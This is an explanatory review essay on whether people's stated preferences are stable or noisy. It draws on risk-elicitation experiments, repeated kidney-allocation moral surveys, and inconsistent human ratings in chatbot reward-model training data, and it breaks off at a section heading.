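Even a person who made no errors could get different scores from different tasks. *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* (Goossens, Knoef and colleagues, 2022) compared three tasks completed by 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers. The members first made five choices between a safer and a riskier pension. They also picked one of four pensions and divided 10,000 euros in vouchers between an earlier and a later date. From each task, the researchers estimated the risk-aversion parameter that Holt and Laury call r. The median was 5.6 for the series of choices, 3.1 for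 the choice among four pensions and 0.2 for the vouchers.

To find out how much of this came from the tasks themselves, Goossens and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with known, fixed risk attitudes completing all three tasks. The simulated people's true average was 4.3. Even when they followed their preferences exactly, the four-pension task gave an average of only 2.6, because it has four possible results and can't register extreme caution. When half of them answered at random, the voucher task gave a median of 0.2, although the true median was 2.6. A system using that task would have treated a mostly cautious group as nearly indifferent to risk.

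The researchers also scored each person's consistency from 0 to 2 by counting how many of the other two tasks matched the four-pension task.

| Group | Average consistency score |
|---|---|
| Simulated people who follow their preferences exactly | 1.97 |
| Simulated people, half of whom answer at random | 0.90 |
| Pension fund members | 0.63 |
| Simulated people who all answer at random | 0.49 |

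Only about 10 percent of the members were consistent across both comparisons. Goossens and colleagues conclude that the results look like those of a population in which at least half answer at random, perhaps because they are confused or don't know their preferences.

The simulation doesn't establish that this is a count of non-attitudes. It includes fixed preferences, noise and random answers, but nobody who answers systematically but in a different way on each task. Such people would also score low.

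The voucher task is also an odd measure of risk attitude, because every payment in it is certain. Choices in the task reveal risk aversion only if people apply the same utility function to decisions about risk and decisions about waiting.

### When noise looks like a risk attitude

Random answers can bias a measured preference. In an example from Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues, a task has ten choices, and the riskier option has the higher expected value in seven of them. A risk-neutral person picks the safer option three times. Someone who answers at random picks it five times on average, so the researcher records a mild aversion to risk that isn't there.

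The paid list that Dohmen and colleagues used has the same bias. The lottery is worth 150 euros on average, and the sure payment rises from 0 to 190 euros, so a risk-neutral person takes the lottery in about 15 of the 20 rows. Someone choosing at random takes it in about ten and so looks risk-averse. Some of the 78 percent they classed as risk-averse may therefore have been answering carelessly. If most of the sure payments were above 150 euros, the same careless people would look risk-seeking.

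This may explain a long-running disagreement in which some researchers found that people with higher cognitive ability were less risk-averse and others found the reverse. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible relationship between ability and risk aversion. The apparent relationships depended on whether each task misclassified random answers as risk-averse or risk-seeking. *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* (2020) estimates noise and preference separately and similarly finds that cognitive ability is related to noise rather than to risk preference. Age and education were also strongly related to noise.

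A program that ignores this could give people with less education systematically different portfolios because they found the questions harder.

### Doubt about one's own answer

Errors can also lean in a particular direction. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about which decision is best for them. In their account, people in doubt give answers closer to the middle, so they respond too little to differences in probability.

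Suppose a risk-neutral man prices chances of winning $25 on a scale from $0 to $25. He gives a weight of 0.7 to what the chance is really worth to him and 0.3 to the middle of the scale:

- 10 percent chance: 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50
- 90 percent chance: 0.7 × $22.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $19.50

He appears to seek risk when the chance is small and avoid it when the chance is large. Prospect theory attributes the same pattern to how people weigh probabilities, but here it comes entirely from doubt.

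Researchers measure cognitive uncertainty by asking people how sure they are of their decision. When the decision involves a lottery, a respondent may think the question is about how likely the lottery is to pay out. In a comprehension check quoted in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, participants choose between these two readings. The note responds to a 2026 paper in which Bernheim and colleagues tested whether cognitive uncertainty reliably indicates a mistake.

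The Dutch pension data give some reason for caution. The typical member was "sure" of their answers on all three tasks, even though answers rarely agreed across tasks. The least certain fifth appeared less risk-averse than the rest on every task, so a fund that took the estimates literally would give its riskiest pensions to some of the people who were least sure they wanted them.

### Lotteries without the risk

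Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether apparent risk attitudes also appear when there is no risk. Participants saw a description of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and chose between the boxes and a series of sure sums. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter pays the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

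The 184 participants in the main experiment nevertheless priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the opposite for losses. This pattern was about 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who departed further from expected value with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (correlation 0.68). Oprea classified 82 percent as showing the pattern in mirrors, which involve no risk, and only 14 percent as showing it in lotteries alone.

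Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic wasn't the cause. Oprea thinks people avoid the effort of working out a proper value and use a rough shortcut instead. In another version, participants stated a price directly instead of choosing from a list, which moved their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

A dislike of complicated options need not be a mistake. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) makes it part of the preference:

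V(p) = expected utility of p − λ × C(p)

C(p) is the complexity of lottery p, and λ is how much the person dislikes complexity. An investor with a positive λ might reasonably accept a lower return for a fund she understands. But a simple dislike of complexity would lower the price people put on every mirror, and Oprea's participants priced some mirrors too high.

### The dispute over the mirrors

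Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the original results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly their expected value and lotteries in line with prospect theory.

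On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance. In earlier experiments, about 3 percent did. Someone who answers at random will tend to price the small chance too high and the large chance too low, because most of the scale lies above the small chance's expected value of $2.50 and below the large chance's expected value of $22.50. A revised abstract in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* argues that noise would also produce the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, since a careless person would answer both kinds of question carelessly.

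Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answers that the result depends on using the median. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75 percent of individual errors went in that direction. Valuations of mirrors and lotteries also remained correlated. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants worked through the questions. Simonsohn (2025) defends the median in *"Complexity" 2*. In a second reply to the blog, Oprea calls the median a fine statistic but says it hides the lopsided errors in these data.

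The two summaries are compatible, because the median will be right and the average wrong if just over half of the careful participants price a mirror correctly and most of the others err in the same direction. That would mean many people who understand the task can tell a lottery from a mirror and respond to risk, while a sizeable minority show the pattern even when there is no risk.

Experiments in which people choose between two options could help, because random answers move the results towards an even split and can't be mistaken for prospect theory. The results so far conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Vieider in which choices over mirrors were nearly identical to choices over lotteries, but Simonsohn reports one by George Wu in which they differed greatly.

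Both sides accept that measurement error can look like a risk attitude and that experimenters have paid too little attention to it, but they disagree about how much of the older evidence it explains. Oprea's data are a poor guide to that question because they contain many more incoherent answers. They are better evidence that a format can make people who face no risk appear to have a risk attitude.

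### Error that depends on the format

The noise models work best when errors are random. Much of the evidence concerns errors that depend on how the researcher asks, which a defender of stable preferences can add as a separate term:

answer = preference + effect of the format + random error

Suppose a client rates her risk tolerance at 7 out of 10, but a lottery task, converted to the same scale, gives a 3. Her preference might be 5, with the self-rating two points too high and the task two points too low. It might be 7, with the task four points too low. Or she may have no preference independent of the formats and construct a 7 in one and a 3 in the other. All three explanations predict the same two answers next month.

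Duplicate measures can't separate a respondent's preference from the effect of the question format either. If each format has a steady effect on her answers, that effect appears in both versions, and the correction for noise counts it as part of her preference. Critics of chatbot training object to its noise models for similar reasons.

Loomes and Pogrebna's participants show how large the steady part can be. Their stated values for different long shots had a correlation of 0.92, so those values contained little random error, but their correlation with the values inferred from choices was only 0.17. Even if the inferred values had a reliability as low as 0.5, correcting for random error with the attenuation formula would raise that correlation to just 0.25.

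A researcher can sometimes detect the effect of a format by changing it. If the man who priced chances of winning $25 saw a scale running up to $50 instead, and still gave its middle a weight of 0.3, his price for the 10 percent chance would rise from $5.50 to $9.25. Purely random error would not produce this shift. But someone who thinks preferences are constructed would also expect it, because a person with no price in mind may take the scale as a hint about what is reasonable. The defender of stable preferences calls the extra $3.75 a bias because he assumes the man has a true value of $2.50. For a mirror, that value can be calculated. For a real lottery, the only evidence for it is the man's other answers, which were also given in some format.

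## Repeated surveys about who should receive a kidney

Most of the evidence so far concerns risk, and most of it comes from people who answered each question only once or twice. In surveys about who should receive a kidney, researchers who study moral choices have shown people the same choice up to 20 times in two weeks, so they can see directly how much one person's answers vary.

### From public opinion to an allocation program

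A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. Kidney exchanges let such pairs swap donors, and in several countries a computer program chooses the swaps. The program often gives some patients priority, using weights that a committee chose ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to derive the weights from people's moral judgments instead.

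First, 100 people said which attributes of a patient the policy ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between invented patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight profiles once, in a single survey.

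Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into weights with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p:

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks has a score of 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission has a score of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81 percent of the time.

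The program used these scores only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. In simulations, it still matched patients with the most popular profile nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made little difference, so moderate errors in the scores may not matter if the order is right. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and don't recommend using the results in a real exchange. Later projects have mostly continued to survey people only once.

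### The same pairs over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies to find out whether people would make the same choices again, recruiting 30 people for the first and 82 for the second. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

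Three of the six pairs of patients had an obvious favourite, and the other three were meant to divide people. In one of the difficult pairs in the second study, patient A was underweight, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and would gain 10 years of life. Patient B was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years and would gain 20 years. Patient B would also be able to work longer hours.

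In the second study, people gave their usual answer to the easy pairs at least 99 percent of the time. For the difficult pairs, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time on average. Only one of the difficult pairs in the first study divided people much, and its average was 90 percent. Boerstler and colleagues put the instability on controversial pairs at around 10 to 18 percent, but these averages correspond to 10 to 14 percent.

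Some participants always chose the same patient in a difficult pair, while others chose each patient half the time. Only five of the 52 participants in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

In the difficult pair described above, participants chose patient A 53 percent of the time. This nearly even split mostly reflects disagreement between people, because individuals gave their own usual answer 86 percent of the time. Most people therefore had some preference to report, even on a question they had probably never considered.

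In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with a similar design. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions out of a possible five. Consecutive sessions were about two days apart. Each invented patient had eight features, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when some features favoured one patient and others favoured the other.

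Even on the easier pairs, people reversed their choices more often than in the earlier studies. The studies used different pairs, and Boerstler and colleagues had accepted only people with excellent records on previous surveys, who may have been more careful.

### What a stability score of 0.8 means

Both teams measure response stability, which for one person and one pair is:

response stability = times the person chose their most frequent answer / times they saw the pair

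The lowest possible score is 0.5, because one of two patients must receive at least half of the choices. But even someone who decides by tossing a coin will usually score higher. In ten tosses, an exact five-five split happens only about a quarter of the time. The more frequent side comes up 6.23 times on average, which gives a score of about 0.62. With fewer presentations, chance produces higher scores.

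| Times the person sees the pair | Average score from tossing a coin |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.59 |

A score of 0.80 over ten presentations is therefore slightly less than halfway between random answering and perfect consistency. A group average of 0.80 could mean that some respondents answer consistently and others at random, or that everyone slips occasionally.

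The score also makes a single survey look more dependable than it is. Suppose a woman chooses patient A eight times out of ten. Her instability score is 20 percent, but two of her answers picked at random will conflict 36 percent of the time (16 of the 45 possible pairs), because either one could be the unusual answer.

### Whether people's rules drift

The repeated pairs make up a small part of each session. To use the other answers, both teams fitted statistical models to each person's choices in each session, then checked whether that person's models from different sessions made the same predictions for new pairs.

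Keswani and colleagues call this model stability. They fit a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, to a person's 60 answers from one session, and another to the answers from a second session. Both models then predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs. The measure corrects their agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

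If two models each pick patient A half the time, they will agree on 50 percent of pairs by chance. Models that agree on 85 percent therefore have a model stability of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Unlike response stability, this measure is zero when agreement is no better than chance.

Boerstler and colleagues report agreement without correcting it for chance, but they provide two useful comparisons. One is a simulated person who always follows a fixed rule, giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer and using the other features only to break ties. The other is the agreement between models of different people. The last column of the table corrects the results of their second study for chance, assuming that each model picks patient A half the time.

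| Models compared | Average agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 89% | 0.77 |
| Same real person, different sessions | 80% | 0.59 |
| Different real people | 73% | 0.47 |

Even a simulated person who is perfectly consistent gets models that disagree on 11 percent of pairs, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine the rule. For real people, the disagreement is nine percentage points higher. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person never makes mistakes, and real people's mistakes would make their models differ even if their rule stayed the same. A fairer comparison would have the simulated person make mistakes about as often as real participants did on the repeated pairs.

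Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. They found that model stability was lower when sessions were further apart, which constant noise wouldn't explain. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and because it pools everyone's sessions, it could partly reflect differences between people who returned quickly and people who took longer.

### How instability affects predictions

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants at the median on response stability and again on model stability. Of these, 147 were in the more stable half on both measures and 153 were in the less stable half on both. The two measures were closely correlated (0.65), as expected if inconsistent answers lead to inconsistent models.

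They then trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for those who were more stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors overall.

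A model can have a higher error rate even if it learned the right preferences. If someone departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time on difficult pairs, a model that always predicts her usual answer will be wrong on a fifth of them. A rise in errors over time is more informative. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session became less accurate as they answered more questions in later sessions. The trend was clear for three of the four sessions used to train models.

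Random reversals in people's answers partly cancel out when a policy pools the answers of hundreds of people, but not when a program learns one doctor's views to advise that doctor.

### A change of mind or noise

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preferences from arbitrary ones. A participant might think harder about what dependents need and give them more weight from then on, or she might overlook them one day because she is tired. The researchers think an AI system should take account of her new judgment but not her tiredness.

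Some of the evidence from Keswani and colleagues suggests that the instability is noise. A person's answers were less stable when the weights fitted to her other answers gave the two patients similar scores. Answers were also less stable among people who used more features or took longer to respond. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is therefore not just random, since it is related to how people think. But a fixed preference with random error would also produce more reversals between patients with similar scores, as random utility models predict.

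The errors don't seem to come from haste. On the difficult choice between the underweight and the obese patient, Boerstler and colleagues' participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Misclicks are also an unlikely explanation, because a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

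Some people may be indifferent between two patients with similar scores. If so, choosing A one day and B the next would be consistent with a stable preference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would not be indifferent to the choice, and suggest that a system should model when a person has no preference.

Other evidence points to real change. Keswani and colleagues measured how widely each fitted model spread its weight over the eight features, using a quantity called entropy:

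entropy = −Σ w × ln(w)

Here w is a feature's share of the total weight. Entropy is zero if a person uses only one feature and about 2.08 if they weight all eight equally. Entropy fell from session to session among people with more stable responses, who relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them.

Participants may have worked out what mattered to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely's account of practice would predict, or become bored and looked for a shortcut. At the end of the last session, people with stable responses reported that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested. This is a slight reason to suspect a shortcut, though the difference between the groups was only borderline significant and there was no such difference in how people ranked the features. In either case, consistent answers may leave out things the person thinks are important.

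Among the least stable participants, the weights on different features kept shifting. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total shift. But their measure adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can't go down, and noise alone would produce a positive correlation. The least stable participants also answered faster than participants with unstable responses but stable models, which may mean they thought less about each pair.

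### Patterns that could separate the two

Response stability ignores the order of the answers, which would reveal a change of mind. The table shows three invented people who each see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions. All three choose patient A six times and patient B four times, so they all score 0.6, slightly below the average score from choosing by coin toss.

| Answers in the five sessions | Sessions with conflicting answers | Likely explanation |
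|---|---|---|
| AA, AA, AA, BB, BB | 0 of 5 | A change of mind after the third session |
| AA, BB, AA, BB, AA | 0 of 5 | Something that varies from day to day, such as mood |
| AB, AB, BA, AB, AA | 4 of 5 | Noise or indifference |

Both research teams showed pairs twice within a session, so their data could support this kind of comparison, although ten answers from one person would rarely give such a clear pattern. Timing could also help explain why people use fewer features. If they are tired, they should use more features again at the start of the next session, after a rest, whereas if they have settled on a view, they should keep using the simpler rule.

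Even a lasting change might not be legitimate, since a person could adopt a shortcut permanently. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell why someone changed from choices alone, even choices collected over several sessions, and that future surveys need to ask people for their reasons.

### What people say while choosing

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports on 2024 interviews in which researchers did ask 20 people in the United States for their reasons. The interviews used two of the difficult pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' research and a third pair tailored to each person.

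Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then found themselves using it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. People seem to have been constructing their preferences, but from considerations they could defend. The interview may have caused some of the changes, because people had to find reasons that a survey wouldn't have asked for.

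The interviews also suggest how a person with fixed values could give different answers. Several people wanted more information about the patients. If a description mentions only "dependents", someone who cares about young children might imagine toddlers one day and teenagers the next. Her answer would change with her assumption about the patient, and a survey that records only A or B would count that change as instability.

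Many people also used rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal changes in a feature. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but declined to weigh one child losing a parent against two children losing one. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or counted dependents only if the patient was young. A model that adds the same amount for each dependent will mispredict such people's choices, however stable their views are.

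People could also reach their decisions in different ways. In one pair, patient A had a dependent but would gain only 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant found the choice very difficult and chose B because of the extra years of life. Another thought the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, and chose A, who had waited longer. The resulting data would contain one vote for each patient and no sign that either participant had struggled.

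### Letting a program choose the questions

Because people can answer only a limited number of questions, some researchers use active learning, in which a program chooses the next question based on a person's earlier answers. The program picks the question that is expected to reveal the most about the person's preferences. This is often one where the person finds the options almost equally good, and people answer those questions least consistently.

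In their 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues compared this approach with asking random questions, using simulated people. In some simulations, the person's preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. When patients had five features, the better of two active learning methods usually recovered fairly quickly. When patients had ten features and the change came late, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions to suit the old preferences.

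They also simulated two kinds of noise. In the first, the person had fixed weights for the features but made random errors when comparing the patients' scores. The better active learning method beat random questions even with a lot of this noise. In the second, the weights varied randomly from question to question, which is closer to a preference that people construct each time. Active learning then had little or no advantage unless the variation was small. The method's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether people's preferences are stable.

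One remedy they suggest is to discard a person's first answers or give them less weight. This makes sense if people are still working out their views at the start. But if people get tired and start taking shortcuts, it would discard their most careful answers. It is partly an ethical question which answers a system should follow, but even a designer who has settled that question would need to know why the answers changed.

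### Lay people, invented patients and short gaps

All of this research used members of the public, whose choices affected no one. Transplant doctors might be more consistent because they have more practice, and patients might be more consistent because they have more at stake. Boerstler and colleagues also caution that their samples were small and mostly American, and that other moral questions might give different results.

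The remaining participants may not be typical either. Keswani and colleagues' results come from fewer than a third of the people they recruited, because the rest dropped out or failed attention checks. If those people were less careful, a one-off survey of everyone would contain more noise than these figures suggest. Some participants may also have recognised the repeated pairs despite the shuffling, which would have made their answers look steadier.

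Five sessions took about eight days on average, and the longest study lasted only two weeks. Few people's circumstances or basic values change in that time, so most of the reversals probably have other causes. But an allocation policy might stay in force for years, and these surveys can't show how many people would still agree with their own answers after that long.

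## Repeated ratings in the data used to train chatbots

Developers train chatbots on far more human judgments than the kidney surveys collected, but they rarely ask anyone to judge the same answer twice. In RLHF, a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict people's choices or scores. It assigns each answer a number R, and developers tune the chatbot to produce answers with a higher R. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that reward models usually treat choices between two answers as a random utility model does, with R in place of utility and the noise level T set to 1.

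This allows for random slips, but it treats every judgment as evidence of one fixed R per answer. Suppose annotators choose answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time. R(A) then ends up about 1.1 higher than R(B), because 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 0.75. Everyone might have the same weak preference for A, or three quarters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or half might always prefer A while the other half have no preference and pick at random. If each person judges the pair only once, the data can't distinguish these cases.

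### Different scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. One was PRISM, for which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to chatbots in late 2023 and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The other was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which American annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and called a pair of ratings from the same person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

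Both counts include many ratings that don't conflict. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM pairs, but only 65 pairs also had identical answers. In the rest, people had given different scores to different answers.

The PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. People rated that prompt more than 15 points higher about 106 times. The detailed analysis classes these ratings as consistent, but they make up 44 percent of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

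Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and report that 55 percent of them are inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four chatbots' answers to each opening prompt, so most pairs in this larger set may be different answers to the same question. Neither 20 nor 55 percent is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

### Identical exchanges, different scores

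For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the cases where the same person had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot. This left 44 inconsistent pairs, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted the pairs by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
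| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the shares don't describe ratings in general. They acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are. Forty-four conflicts would be a serious problem if they came from 100 repeated ratings, but a minor one if they came from 5,000.

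The classes also depend largely on the content of the exchange, since one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual exchanges and none of the other 18. This pattern follows in large part from how they assigned the classes, though they see it as a sign that the classes are meaningful. A careless rater could have produced any of the 44 cases.

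People also probably did not give these scores at different times. After the opening prompt, PRISM participants saw two answers from a single chatbot at each turn, and a chatbot will sometimes produce the same short reply twice. Several of the published prompts clearly come from the middle of a conversation, such as "Do you want to change the topic?" In such cases, the participant probably scored both copies within seconds. In four of the nine published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, so some people may have left a slider in the middle. These cases are evidence that a single score can be mostly noise, but they are little help in judging how long a preference lasts.

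### The same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues judged the other three pairs of PluriHarms prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. On these pairs, 16.7 percent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
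| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The researchers attribute the large gaps to constructed preferences. The reactor pair fits this explanation best because changing the wording moved people in a common direction, lowering the average by 15 points. In the app pair, nearly as many individuals had large gaps, but the gaps cancelled out. This pattern looks more like random error or people reacting to different words in the prompt.

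One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. For example, the second reactor prompt, a request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", sounds more like ordinary engineering than the first. A follow-up survey also found some sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers would use. Since PluriHarms annotators rated each prompt only once, the researchers grouped the prompts by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

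inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average. For 18.6 percent of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

This ratio can be high even for someone whose views are stable. Suppose two annotators each rate five requests about privacy and five about self-harm. One scores every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 50. Her ratings don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is zero. The other judges each request by its details, and in both themes she scores three requests 10 and two 90. Her ratings vary as much within a theme as overall, so her ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet both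 women might repeat their own scores exactly next month. The woman with the higher ratio also has the lower average, 42 compared with 70, so stable views could produce the link between inconsistency and leniency.

The reversed verdicts are also hard to interpret because verdicts on borderline prompts will change whenever the pool of annotators changes. In the simulations, each verdict came from five randomly drawn annotators. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when the researchers drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Comparing these results with those from randomly chosen halves would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency. If the excluded people simply have more permissive views, dropping them would make a chatbot stricter without making the data more valid.

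### Inattention, noise and averaging

Inattention could explain many of the conflicting ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. This only partly answers the objection, because someone can pass an attention check and still score a greeting carelessly, and people probably take the least care on prompts where the score seems to matter least.

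A defender of stable preferences could instead improve the noise model, for instance by estimating how strict each annotator is and how ambiguous each prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this is possible, but they argue that a single noise model would blur the distinction between non-attitudes, which developers should discard, and constructed preferences, which may call for a better question. They add that ordinary noise models can't easily account for errors that lean towards leniency, although estimating each annotator's strictness would probably capture much of that.

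Averaging thousands of ratings would remove random errors, but not a wording effect that pushes most people the same way. With a thousand more raters, the average scores for the two reactor prompts would probably still be about 15 points apart.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests that developers could have a problem with their data and not know it, even if they feel that current methods work well enough. Annotators in its experiments didn't notice when the researchers swapped their preferences, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels looked normal on the standard metrics. Failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary, since people may forget which of two similar answers they picked.

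Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether removing inconsistent ratings improves a trained model. They estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items to check for inconsistency would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

### Judging the same answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small repeat test. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person and the other didn't. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

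The ten raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. The figure was 74 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the remaining cases were ties rather than reversals, because raters could also say that the answers were about the same. If they had answered at random, with ties as common as in the full dataset, they would have picked the same answer only about 41 percent of the time, so most of them seem to have had some preference to report. Ten people are too few to establish that strong preferences are steadier than weak ones, but the researchers kept only the "much better" judgments for their reward model.

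That model predicted 72.8 percent of people's choices, close to the 74 percent rate at which people agreed with themselves. A model could in principle exceed 74 percent by predicting each person's usual answer, because two answers from the same person match each other less often than either one matches the usual answer. Ignoring ties, people who agree with themselves 74 percent of the time could be giving their usual answer about 85 percent of the time, much as in the difficult kidney choices.

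### Scores, rankings and prices

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk with four chatbots about each of four subjects. After each subject, participants scored the conversations from 0 to 100, ranked the chatbots, and gave the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each.

People's scores and rankings put the same chatbot first 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Scores and prices agreed on the favourite 72 percent of the time. Agreement between what people said and what they did, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, was much lower, at about 30 to 39 percent. Curiosity could explain some of that gap, since people made this first choice before they had talked with any of the chatbots at length.

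The disagreements between scores, rankings and prices differ from the preference reversals with bets, where pricing systematically favoured the long shot. All three methods put the four chatbots in the same order on average. The average scores of the two best chatbots were only 1.5 points apart, so many people may simply have made mistakes when comparing chatbots they found almost equally good.

The format may affect how well annotators agree with one another. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic judgments, annotators agreed more when they compared two items than when they scored items one at a time. Some gave the highest or lowest score 10 percent of the time and others 81 percent, so the same score could mean different things from different people. Comparisons avoid that problem, but agreement between annotators doesn't show that any of them would make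 the same choice again.

### What people ask for and what they score highly

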